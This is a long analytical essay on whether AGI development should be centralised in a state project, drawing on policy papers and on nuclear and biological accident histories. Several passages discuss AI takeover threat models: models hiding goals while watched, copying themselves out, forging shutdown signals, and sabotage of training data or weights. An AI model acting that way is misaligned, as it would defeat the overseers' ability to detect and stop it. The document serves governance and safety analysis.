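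A government could create a state project by merging the leading companies, or by choosing one and stopping the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his widely read essay series Situational Awareness (2024). He expected the laboratories to agree more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) to join a national effort. The AI companies, the large cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

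OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta would then stop training frontier models. They could presumably keep selling their existing models, as well as products built on whatever the project released. A merger would keep most of their expertise but put teams with different approaches to safety under one management. Choosing a single company would keep one working team together and leave the others' staff to find new jobs.

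Most start-ups build products on other companies' models, so under a single state project they would lose their choice of supplier but could stay in business. A start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would have to join the project, stay below the legal threshold or move abroad. Academics who study frontier models would depend on the project for access.

Under a government monopoly, no American developer could lawfully publish the weights of a new frontier model. Aschenbrenner thought that open models a couple of years behind the frontier would survive and help spread the benefits. That lag gives only limited protection against unaligned AI. For example, if the project's models became too capable to correct in 2028, open models would reach the same level around 2030.

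Some researchers might want to join the project but be unable to. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reported that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and treated this as a security problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that a project staffed by top researchers would have to include many Chinese nationals anyway. A strict clearance rule would therefore exclude some of the best researchers, while a lenient one would weaken security. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that extreme security measures might also deter top researchers.

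Nobody knows where the displaced researchers would go. Many could move to companies that build applications, and some to foreign laboratories, taking their knowledge of how to train frontier models with them. Those who stayed in research at home would have good reason to seek more capability from small training runs, because large ones would be illegal. If they succeeded, the threshold on which the monopoly depends would become less effective.

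The monopoly would have no legal force abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could probably afford frontier training, so the main developers outside the monopoly would be the Chinese laboratories. Aschenbrenner also wanted to bring in allies that hold part of the industry, such as Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and the chip-making economies of East Asia.

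### Why enforcement would run through compute

Training frontier AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues compared these chips to uranium, a physical material that governments could track to limit nuclear weapons. They proposed keeping inventories of advanced chips, monitoring shipments and adding features that reveal a chip's location.

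In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explained how the US president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to create a monopoly without buying any companies. The act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities those contracts require. If the state project had first claim on chips and data centres, too few might remain for anyone else to train a frontier model. She cautioned that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

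A state project would also gain the compute it took away from private developers. Suppose five companies have equal shares and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. By pooling the shares, the project could do a run five times as large as any one company's, a size the companies would otherwise have reached about 14 months later. The project would not have to use this capacity at once and could spend much of it on safety research. But a government that took over to beat China would be tempted to do the largest run it could, and its staff would then have to control a model much stronger than any they had studied.

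Compute controls also have gaps. Rendall and colleagues expected that better algorithms would eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Training a finished model further also takes much less compute than training one from scratch, so someone who stole or downloaded the weights could change the model's behaviour without a large cluster.

Control of compute does not in itself favour a monopoly, because a regulator could use the same information to limit how fast private companies develop AI.

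### One Western project or several

The most systematic comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. Forethought is a research institute that studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson consider what would change if all Western AGI development, which in practice is mostly American, came under one project.

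A single state project would have no domestic rivals, though teams inside it might still compete with each other. Forethought expected the benefit of removing domestic competition to be smaller than it looks, partly because regulation could restrain private companies too. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers want them and can recognise them.

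That last condition matters a great deal for unaligned AI. Customers will notice a model that invents facts or deletes their files, but they cannot detect a hidden goal in a model that behaves well whenever anyone is watching. Competition for customers therefore gives little protection against the most dangerous failures. Scrutiny by rivals may help more, because another frontier developer has the skill to find such a flaw and a motive to expose it.

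How a single American project would affect the race with China is less clear. Forethought argued that a country with a bigger lead has less need to race, so a project that pooled American compute and moved faster at first could slow down later. But China might respond by centralizing its own development, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could also slow the American project.

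For example, suppose that the United States is six months ahead of China, that pooling compute adds eight months to its lead, and that bureaucracy takes away three. The project then has 11 months that it could spend on safety. If China gains six months by centralizing in response, the lead falls to five months, one less than at the start. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities.

The project also might not use a longer lead for safety. Forethought observed that if politicians had justified the takeover by the need to beat China, they might find it harder to approve a pause when one mattered most.

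### Would one project be harder to rob?

Theft of a model can add to the risk from unaligned AI because the thief may lack the knowledge or the wish to control the model. Theft also shortens the lead that a careful developer might have used to work on safety. Many measures against spying, such as strict limits on who can access the weights and how much data can leave a building, would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

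The evidence that companies are vulnerable to foreign spying is worrying, though much of it is anonymous. Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, judged that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. In earlier interviews, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help.

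A government can help secure AI projects without taking them over, however. Forethought expected that the American government could and would provide strong security for several projects, or require it of them. Critics replied that several projects are only as secure as the least secure of them. This is right if their models are similarly capable, since a spy needs to steal only one, but it is less of a problem if the least secure company's model is well behind the others.

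On security alone, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks a national project above one led by the United States with its allies, and an allied project above a corporate one. But other states would also try harder to steal from a national project, and might start sooner. It might also give them more ways in if it had more staff and buildings than the companies it replaced. Forethought concluded that centralizing development would probably keep model weights from less capable thieves but might not stop China, which has the means and the strongest motive to steal them.

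A state project would also inherit many of the companies' weaknesses. Harris and Harris warned that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage, and that moving this production to the United States would take years. They wanted a new data centre with security built in from the start. A takeover announced during a crisis would leave no time to build one, so the project would have to start in the companies' existing data centres.

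### What Forethought's verdict rests on

Forethought concluded, with great uncertainty, that centralizing AI development was "probably net bad" because it could concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to give the public its best systems. It would also be closer to the government, so fewer independent institutions could resist it. A small group might use the project to seize permanent control, perhaps by secretly making the AI loyal to them.

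None of this requires unaligned AI. The same loss of outside experts could also let an accidental flaw go unnoticed, but the note's conclusion does not depend on that. Forethought expected that centralizing would not significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover, because the race with China would probably intensify and regulation could deal with much of the domestic race.

The note also put the probability of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and this estimate affects the verdict. Suppose centralizing removed a tenth of the takeover risk but added two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes were equally bad. Centralizing would be a mistake if the takeover risk was 8%, because it would remove only 0.8 points, but worthwhile if the risk was 50%, because it would remove five.

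But this reversal happens only if centralizing reduces the takeover risk. If it makes no difference, as Forethought expected, someone who thinks catastrophe is likely has no more reason to support it than an optimist has. The main disagreement is therefore about how much one project would reduce that risk. Forethought reached its answer by judgement, without a model, and listed ways the answer could be wrong. Regulation might fail to restrain private companies, securing several companies might be impossible, or China might lack the compute to speed up.

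Several critics thought the note understated the benefits of a single project. One argument was that each independent developer is another chance to build a catastrophic AI by mistake, which is the race models' calculation about independent errors. Another was that power concentration matters only if people still control the AI, so giving it so much weight assumes that alignment will probably succeed.

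One reply was that centralizing would greatly slow progress, which would give safety researchers more time. Its supporters pointed to nuclear fusion, where researchers pursued many designs in the 1960s until funding concentrated on one approach and progress became very slow. Others objected that fusion needed better materials and electronics, so funding may have been concentrated because progress was hard, not the other way around. Supporters considered the Manhattan Project a poor counterexample because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so it started a field rather than centralizing one.

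A slower project would reduce the risk from unaligned AI only if China did not overtake it, or if China slowed down too. If a single project reached a given capability two years earlier than private companies would have, its models would be more dangerous on any particular date, but that would be little evidence of how carefully the project would handle them. It would be fairer to compare the safety knowledge, security and available time that each arrangement would have at the same level of capability.

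Forethought's later paper *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers AI progress so fast that the first AGI project becomes a world government in practice. In that case, it favours a project led by a coalition of democratic governments over a private one, because companies have no experience of governing political power. The argument assumes that alignment is achievable, so it is about who should control an obedient AI.

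### The case for a state project

Aschenbrenner mainly predicted that a state project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it was a good idea, because he thought no government would leave a decisive military technology to a start-up. But he also argued that a state project would be the least bad way to keep control of superintelligence.

On safety, he argued that a leading company may want to use part of its lead to work on safety, but can do so only if its rivals hold back too, and some may not. Regulation could solve this if AI developed slowly, but he expected AI to soon automate its own research and improve so fast that the situation would change every week. Somebody might then have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety measurements, just as intelligence agencies were reporting that China had stolen the weights. He thought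 only a government could provide a chain of command fit for such decisions.

Slow rules would be a serious problem in those conditions, but a chain of command only determines who decides. The official in charge would have the same ambiguous measurements as a company executive and would fear China more. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that a government project might not be competent. He also gave its leader the task of building AGI "fast", which conflicts with using the lead to proceed cautiously.

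Rendall and colleagues doubted that the United States would use its lead as he hoped. His plan requires a government that wants an international safety regime, but they found that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. It also requires China to wait while the United States gains a decisive advantage, and then to accept American terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that the first AGI might be safe enough and that serious misalignment might appear only in later, more powerful systems. A project that had used its lead to make the first AGI safe would then have little of that lead left for the later systems.

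A more modest case for state control relies on governments' interest in stopping dangerous technologies from spreading. States tend to be more patient than companies, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enemies. Governments that controlled their own AI projects might similarly agree to prevent new ones, so that fewer people could make a reckless decision. But the remaining competitors would be states with armies and a history of distrust.

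According to Futurism, Altman told followers that he had thought "for a long time" that a government project might be better, but he did not explain how a government would make AGI safer. His view therefore adds little to these arguments, though it shows that the idea has support from someone who would lose a good deal of control under it.

How the government organised the project could matter more than government control itself. Hastings-Woodhouse, who took no position on whether to centralise, proposed a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model. Staff could call an emergency pause, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the managers would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. She also suggested giving each promising approach to alignment its own team, which would preserve some of the variety that several companies provide.

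For urgent warnings, she pointed to CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. CRITIC shows that a state can build a fast channel for bad news. It would be harder to ensure that a president who had promised to win the race acted on a warning. A board that only Congress could protect would also depend on Congress doing so under pressure.

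### How a crash programme could defeat itself

The usual case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman granted both assumptions and argued that they make the race too dangerous to enter.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It could try to steal the results or attack the project before it succeeded. The project would lose its lead if its security were poor, but excellent security might provoke a war. Secrecy is unlikely to solve this because satellites, power use and chip purchases would reveal so large a project. China might not attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

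The same assumptions raise the risk of unaligned AI. A system that could overpower every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very quickly, perhaps by automating AI research, to gain such an advantage before others caught up. Safety methods that worked on one version might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

A rational state might still take the risk if it expected its rival to do so. Katzke and Futerman gave the example of an American government that thinks building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would take the smaller risk and build it.

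They argued that the way out of a race is to change what each side expects the other to do. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by holding back if the other does. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. The real payoffs are unknown, but if they follow this pattern, a way to verify restraint could do more for safety than a larger lead.

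The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two people who have run technology companies, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also rejected a national crash programme but relied on threats to prevent it. They argued that a state trying to monopolize superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, and called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or weights, then launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb the data centre. Building the data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

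If the threat worked, it would delay superintelligence and make losing control of it less likely than in an unrestrained race. But a threat does not always prevent an attempt to build it, and an actual attack could make matters worse. If a training run went strangely, engineers might not know whether the cause was enemy tampering or the model itself. After several attacks, a government might also hurry to finish before the next one.

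It is unclear how much of this danger comes from state ownership. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that mutual sabotage already described the situation between the United States and China, even though private companies do the work. A rival that feared superintelligence would also have reason to sabotage a company close to building it. Rendall and colleagues also found it hard to imagine a state risking war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, unless an AI was clearly improving itself very fast. A monopoly would probably make an attack more likely, because the work would look like a national bid for dominance and would be concentrated at fewer sites.

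Even without sabotage, officials might accept a much higher risk than they would in peacetime. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that governments in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control. Companies may accept such risks too, but a government can overrule those companies.

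### Bostrom's case for corporate ownership

Bostrom (2025) gives the most developed defence of private ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposed that one or more corporations develop AGI, that people and governments around the world be able to buy their shares, and that the host government regulate the work but promise not to seize it. Foreign rivals could also invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and those with the most votes might be available only to citizens of countries that had accepted a common framework for responsible AI.

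Bostrom's case is partly about fairness. An American state project would leave the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere without ownership or influence, while anyone with enough money could buy shares in a public company. Fairness may be a good reason to prefer his model, but it would not make an AI more likely to do what its makers intended.

The argument about unaligned AI is that shared ownership would weaken the race. If Chinese investors and officials stood to gain from an American company's success, they would have less reason to build a dangerous rival or sabotage the leader. In race models, this corresponds to lower enmity. Bostrom expected only a small effect at present, but thought it might become decisive if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous. China would still have to trust that the United States would let it keep its shares and use the results. Financial returns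 might also do little to reassure a government that believed superintelligence would decide its survival.

Bostrom left open whether there should be one company or several. He argued that if the main danger is misaligned superintelligence, the leading developer may need to pause while its safety team catches up, which is easier without competitors close behind. The government could license a single company, merge its rivals into it or restrict their access to chips. The result would be a private monopoly, unless officials also directed the training runs.

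He also agreed with Aschenbrenner that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. He proposed that the company and the government work closely together, through regular meetings with a task force, officials inside the company or a continuous oversight board. The government could still stop development until the company met safety standards. Since either side could refuse to go ahead, one might stop a mistake that the other had missed, provided that the officials were independent enough to disagree with the company.

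However, some of the protections for investors could make an unaligned AI harder to stop. To deter a government from seizing the company, Bostrom suggested placing data centres and model weights in several countries. The weights could then be stolen from more places, and shutting a model down everywhere at once would require coordinating more authorities. He also suggested that a group of countries send regular coded messages to the data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. He intended this as a defence against expropriation, but it could also let several governments halt a dangerous system, as long as the AI had not learned to forge the messages or moved elsewhere.

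### A monopoly on pre-training only

Davidson has suggested a narrower monopoly that would cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. Under the outline in Forethought's note, a central project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. In a fuller version of the proposal, more than five companies would do this, and the project could do further training only as needed for its tests and to build AI research assistants.

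Only the central project could increase pre-training compute, so Western companies would no longer race to build larger models. The public would still have a choice of suppliers, and the project could not use its technology to dominate other markets or pay for political campaigns. Davidson's main aim was to limit power concentration while still ending the domestic race.

A model's goals may depend heavily on what happens after pre-training. Developers often use reinforcement learning at this stage. It rewards the model for certain results but, as Rendall and colleagues pointed out, leaves the model's reasons for producing them largely unknown. Even under a central project, companies adapting its models would still compete at this stage, and any of them might turn a model that had passed its tests into an unaligned one.

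The limit would therefore also have to cover later training, and each company's version would need its own tests before wide use. The project could keep the weights on its own computers and let companies adapt the models remotely, which would reduce the risk of theft and let it withdraw a dangerous version. The most capable models and research assistants would still be inside the project, where an unaligned system could do harm before any company received it.

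Forethought mentioned an alternative in which all training stays in private hands but a central body must approve any model significantly more capable than existing ones. This body could block a dangerous step at any company, and it would not be judging a project of its own. But it would have to examine several secretive developers instead of one, and its refusals would have little effect unless it could also see how they were using their compute.

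## State and private records with nuclear and biological hazards

Many arguments about a state project are guesses about how officials and executives would behave once they controlled something very dangerous. We can check those guesses against the record of other dangerous technologies. States have made nuclear and biological weapons, and private companies have run reactors, chemical plants and deep-sea oil wells. No company has run anything like the Soviet biological weapons programme, so the private cases come from related industries.

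### What case studies can show

A case study can show how something happened, including who made a decision, what they knew, what pressure they were under and who could have overruled them. The case is a warning for any AI project that would put people in a similar position.

Case studies of famous disasters cannot establish an accident rate, because they don't show how many plants ran safely. Suppose that states run 50 dangerous plants and have four serious accidents, while companies run 5,000 and have 40. Companies would have ten times as many accidents, even though each state plant would be ten times as likely to have one.

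The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Historians mostly study disasters, so they see few of the occasions when somebody noticed a danger and dealt with it. States can hide accidents more easily than companies can, because states can classify them while courts and regulators can demand a company's records, so the known cases probably make states look safer than they are. But states also take on work that no company would pay for, such as growing anthrax for weapons, and part of their bad record comes from the danger of that work. Because the list is short, one case can change the comparison. Adding the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which exploded in 1986, would make states look much worse, and leaving out Bhopal would remove nearly all the deaths on the private side.

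### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The best-known example of care comes from a secret wartime state project. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth. He wondered whether this heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that some of Teller's colleagues did not take this seriously, but J. Robert Oppenheimer did. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, and the physicists immediately began further calculations.

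Fusion could spread through the air only if it heated the air faster than the air lost energy. Fast-moving electrons would radiate energy away, and most of that radiation would escape because air is transparent to it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the rates of heating and loss over a range of temperatures. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely.

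Even then, the energy losses always exceeded the gains. According to the abstract of their 1946 report, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely to start at any temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature that only bombs much larger than those then planned could have reached. Although the first test had taken place a year earlier, the three physicists still called for more work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

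Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) held up this analysis as an example of the discipline that AI developers should apply to claims of catastrophe. Ord was less impressed, because secrecy prevented outside review and the scientists wanted the bomb to work so badly that they might have been too easily satisfied. He suggested that the project could have appointed one team to argue against going ahead and another to redo the analysis independently. A classified AI project could appoint both kinds of team.

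The story has also been exaggerated in retelling. The limit of three in a million that Hendrycks and colleagues attributed to Compton became known through a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Bethe said that ignition was impossible and that no probability was involved.

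Compton and Oppenheimer could have stopped the project, and they had every reason to if the danger was real, since they would have died with everyone else. But their question was also unusually tractable, because they could write down the relevant physics and use pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. Nobody can yet do the same for the goals of an AI model, so an equally conscientious state project might be unable to reach an answer.

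The nuclear programme did produce useful methods. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits American nuclear researchers with the first frameworks for risk analysis.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest American precedent for a government monopoly on AI. It moved the nuclear programme from the army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in January 1947. Under the Act, the government owned all fissile material and, with small exceptions, every plant that could produce it. The Act also banned private patents on nuclear weapons and made information about them secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government.

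Contractors did most of the work, but the Atomic Energy Commission decided what they would make. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

The United States lost its world monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In 1954 a new Atomic Energy Act loosened the government's monopoly at home by allowing companies to build and own reactors under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to both encourage a nuclear power industry and decide whether each reactor was safe enough to run. If it demanded expensive changes, it would slow the industry it was supposed to create.

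The National Interest (2025) drew a favourable lesson for AI from this period, arguing that the United States needs clear, centralized regulation that encourages commercial development. Congress wanted much the same from the Commission in 1954, but regulating and promoting the industry proved hard to combine. In the early 1970s, the Commission held long hearings on the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. Some of its own experts testified that they doubted the systems would work as the Commission assumed, and scientists outside the government made the same criticism. Congress abolished the Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, while a separate agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, did the research and made the weapons.

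This reform gave the new regulator authority only over civilian facilities, and the owner of the weapons plants continued to supervise itself. At Rocky Flats near Denver, where contractors made plutonium parts for bombs, it took a raid by the Federal Bureau of Investigation in 1989 to expose serious breaches of environmental law. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Rockwell had a commercial interest in meeting production targets, and secrecy kept most outsiders from seeing how it met them. An AI project run by a contractor could have both problems.

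S. 2938 would put its AI testing programme in the Department of Energy. If the department also ran a state AI project, it would both develop and test AI, the kind of dual role that Congress found unworkable in 1974, and the secrecy of the work would make that role more difficult.

### Castle Bravo, 1954

The Commission and the armed forces tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about twice the prediction. *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that fallout reached the atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours and overexposed about 665 residents to radiation.

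Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reported that in modern calculations at Los Alamos, lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, played only a small part in the explosion. A second weapons laboratory, Livermore, obtained similar results. The usual explanation for the high yield, that the designers overlooked the energy lithium-7 would add, is therefore false, though Ord repeated it in 2022. Bates and Chadwick suspected some other flaw in the original calculations and thought the real cause might never be fully understood.

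The yield may not have been the main reason for the contamination either. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the standard account, that a miscalculation of the yield caused the accident. Kunkle and Ristvet disagreed, noting that the designers had told the test's scientific leaders eleven days before the explosion that 15 megatons was the upper limit. They argued that even a bomb of the predicted size would have sent a huge cloud into the stratosphere and contaminated the atolls. In their account, the planners' mistake was to expect most of the debris to stay in the stratosphere. The planners based this on the first hydrogen bomb test, Ivy Mike in 1952, whose fallout had seemed to disappear. They had also scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, thousands of times smaller than Bravo, and the resulting estimate placed the inhabited atolls well outside the danger area.

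The critical decision was therefore to leave people where they were. Before Ivy Mike, the military had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll. For the 1954 tests, planners tried to avoid evacuations, partly because Mike had seemed harmless and partly because of budget cuts. They were also in a hurry, because the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953 and the United States was running an emergency programme to produce a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry.

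General Clarkson, the commander, and Alvin Graves, the scientific director, could have postponed the test at their midnight briefing. The briefing officers mentioned Rongelap but judged the winds blowing towards it too slow to matter. The weather had been somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, when the bomb was ready, but Clarkson had orders not to fire before 1 March.

Four weeks later, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the press that the wind had not blown as forecast. The test's commanders told the Commission on 9 April that the forecast had been nearly right, but the story of the shifting wind persisted for decades.

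Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the bomb's designers. But their account still blames the government, for a safety policy rather than a physics error. It also changes what Bravo implies about the ignition check. Ord argued that if top scientists could get Bravo so wrong, nobody should have been 99% sure of their earlier calculation. On Kunkle and Ristvet's account, the designers set an upper limit on the yield, and the actual yield stayed within it. The harm came from a mistaken belief about fallout, for which nobody had prepared a pessimistic case.

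### Windscale, 1957

Britain built two reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for bombs. Fans blew air through a core of graphite and uranium and out through tall chimneys. The graphite built up energy, which operators had to release by heating the core in a controlled way. On 8 October 1957, during the ninth of these operations, the staff thought from the readings that the core was cooling too early, so they heated it again, but their instruments were not in the hottest parts of the core. Two days later they found uranium burning inside it, and on 11 October they put out the fire with water, knowing that this might cause an explosion. Radioactive iodine had already escaped, and the authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland.

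The official inquiry, led by physicist William Penney, blamed the second heating and found that the operators had no adequate manual for the procedure. But the reactor was also doing work it had not been designed for. The government wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could prevent one, and it hoped to win back the American cooperation that the Atomic Energy Act had ended in 1946. To increase production, engineers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans and loaded the reactor with material for making tritium, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs.

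The managers of the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, could have refused these demands or shut the reactor down until they had better instruments, but nobody outside the Authority could force them to do either. Penney was also an insider, since he directed Britain's bomb programme. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a summary of Penney's findings because he feared that the full report would make it harder to work with the Americans. The public could not read the full report until 1988. Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate in 1959 but exempted the Authority's own reactors.

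One precaution that worked was the filters at the top of the chimneys, which John Cockcroft, a senior physicist in the programme, had insisted on adding when construction was well under way. His colleagues considered them a waste, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's folly", but the filters caught much of the radioactive dust. One person with enough authority had therefore made a state project safer.

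### Sverdlovsk, 1979

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. One of the programme's military plants, Compound 19, stood in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the plant into the air, and at least 66 people died.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues, who published their investigation in Science in 1994, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April. By the time the study was published, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

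How the spores escaped is less certain. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said that workers had removed a clogged filter, a supervisor failed to record this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without the filter. Alibek did not witness this. If he was right, the supervisor could have prevented the release by recording the removal. Only the Soviet leadership could have decided against making anthrax in a large city, because the Convention had no inspectors and the programme officially did not exist.

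Secrecy also made the response worse. Local doctors treated patients without knowing they had inhaled weaponized anthrax. The KGB took away medical records, and much of the later evidence survived only because two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples. The programme continued and built a new anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

### Three accidents under private ownership

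The deadliest industrial accident in history happened at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate and started a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of toxic gas over the city. Thousands of people died within days, and some estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000.

None of the plant's defences worked that night. Managers had turned off the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool. The flare tower for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber could not neutralize such a large release. The plant had been losing money, and the company had cut staff and maintenance. Union Carbide has maintained that a disgruntled worker put the water in deliberately, but sabotage would not explain why the refrigeration was off.

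Local managers could have kept the safety systems running, and so could the American parent company, whose own engineers had reported serious hazards at the plant in 1982. The state government could have closed it. Indian public financial institutions owned a minority of the shares in the local company, which supports doubts that small government stakes improve safety.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators, who thought the reactor held too much water, reduced the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. The accident had little to do with saving money. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026) named poor instruments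 and alarms and inadequate training as the root causes.

Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio and the operators had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by the time the valve stuck in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also knew of the Ohio incident and failed to alert other plants.

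Public support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. One company's accident at Three Mile Island had hurt the whole industry, so in December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve each other's safety. Live Science recommended a similar body for AI companies. But most American electricity companies had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and in a close race a safety problem at one helps the others. The nuclear operators also answered to a regulator that could close a plant.

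The blowout at the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico is a clearer case of commercial haste. BP's well was behind schedule, and the rig and its services cost about $1 million a day. On 20 April 2010, BP and rig staff tested whether cement had sealed the well. The pressure readings indicated that it had not, but the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation for them and continued. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 workers. The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well.

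On the rig, managers from BP or Transocean, the rig's owner, could have stopped work when the test failed. A presidential commission found that many decisions by BP, Transocean and the cement contractor, Halliburton, had increased the risk while saving time and money. It also criticized the federal agency that supervised offshore drilling. The agency collected billions of dollars in revenue from the industry it supervised, and the government broke it up after the accident for much the same reason that Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission.

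### Profit, urgency and secrecy

Cost-cutting by owners explains much of what happened at Bhopal and on Deepwater Horizon. A state project would have no shareholders, but it would still face pressure to save money. Budget cuts were one reason for leaving the Marshall Islanders in place. A state project would also have deadlines. BP's managers were trying to finish a well and move the rig, and Britain's were trying to finish a bomb before a treaty could stop them. Both groups carried on without knowing enough about what was happening inside the equipment.

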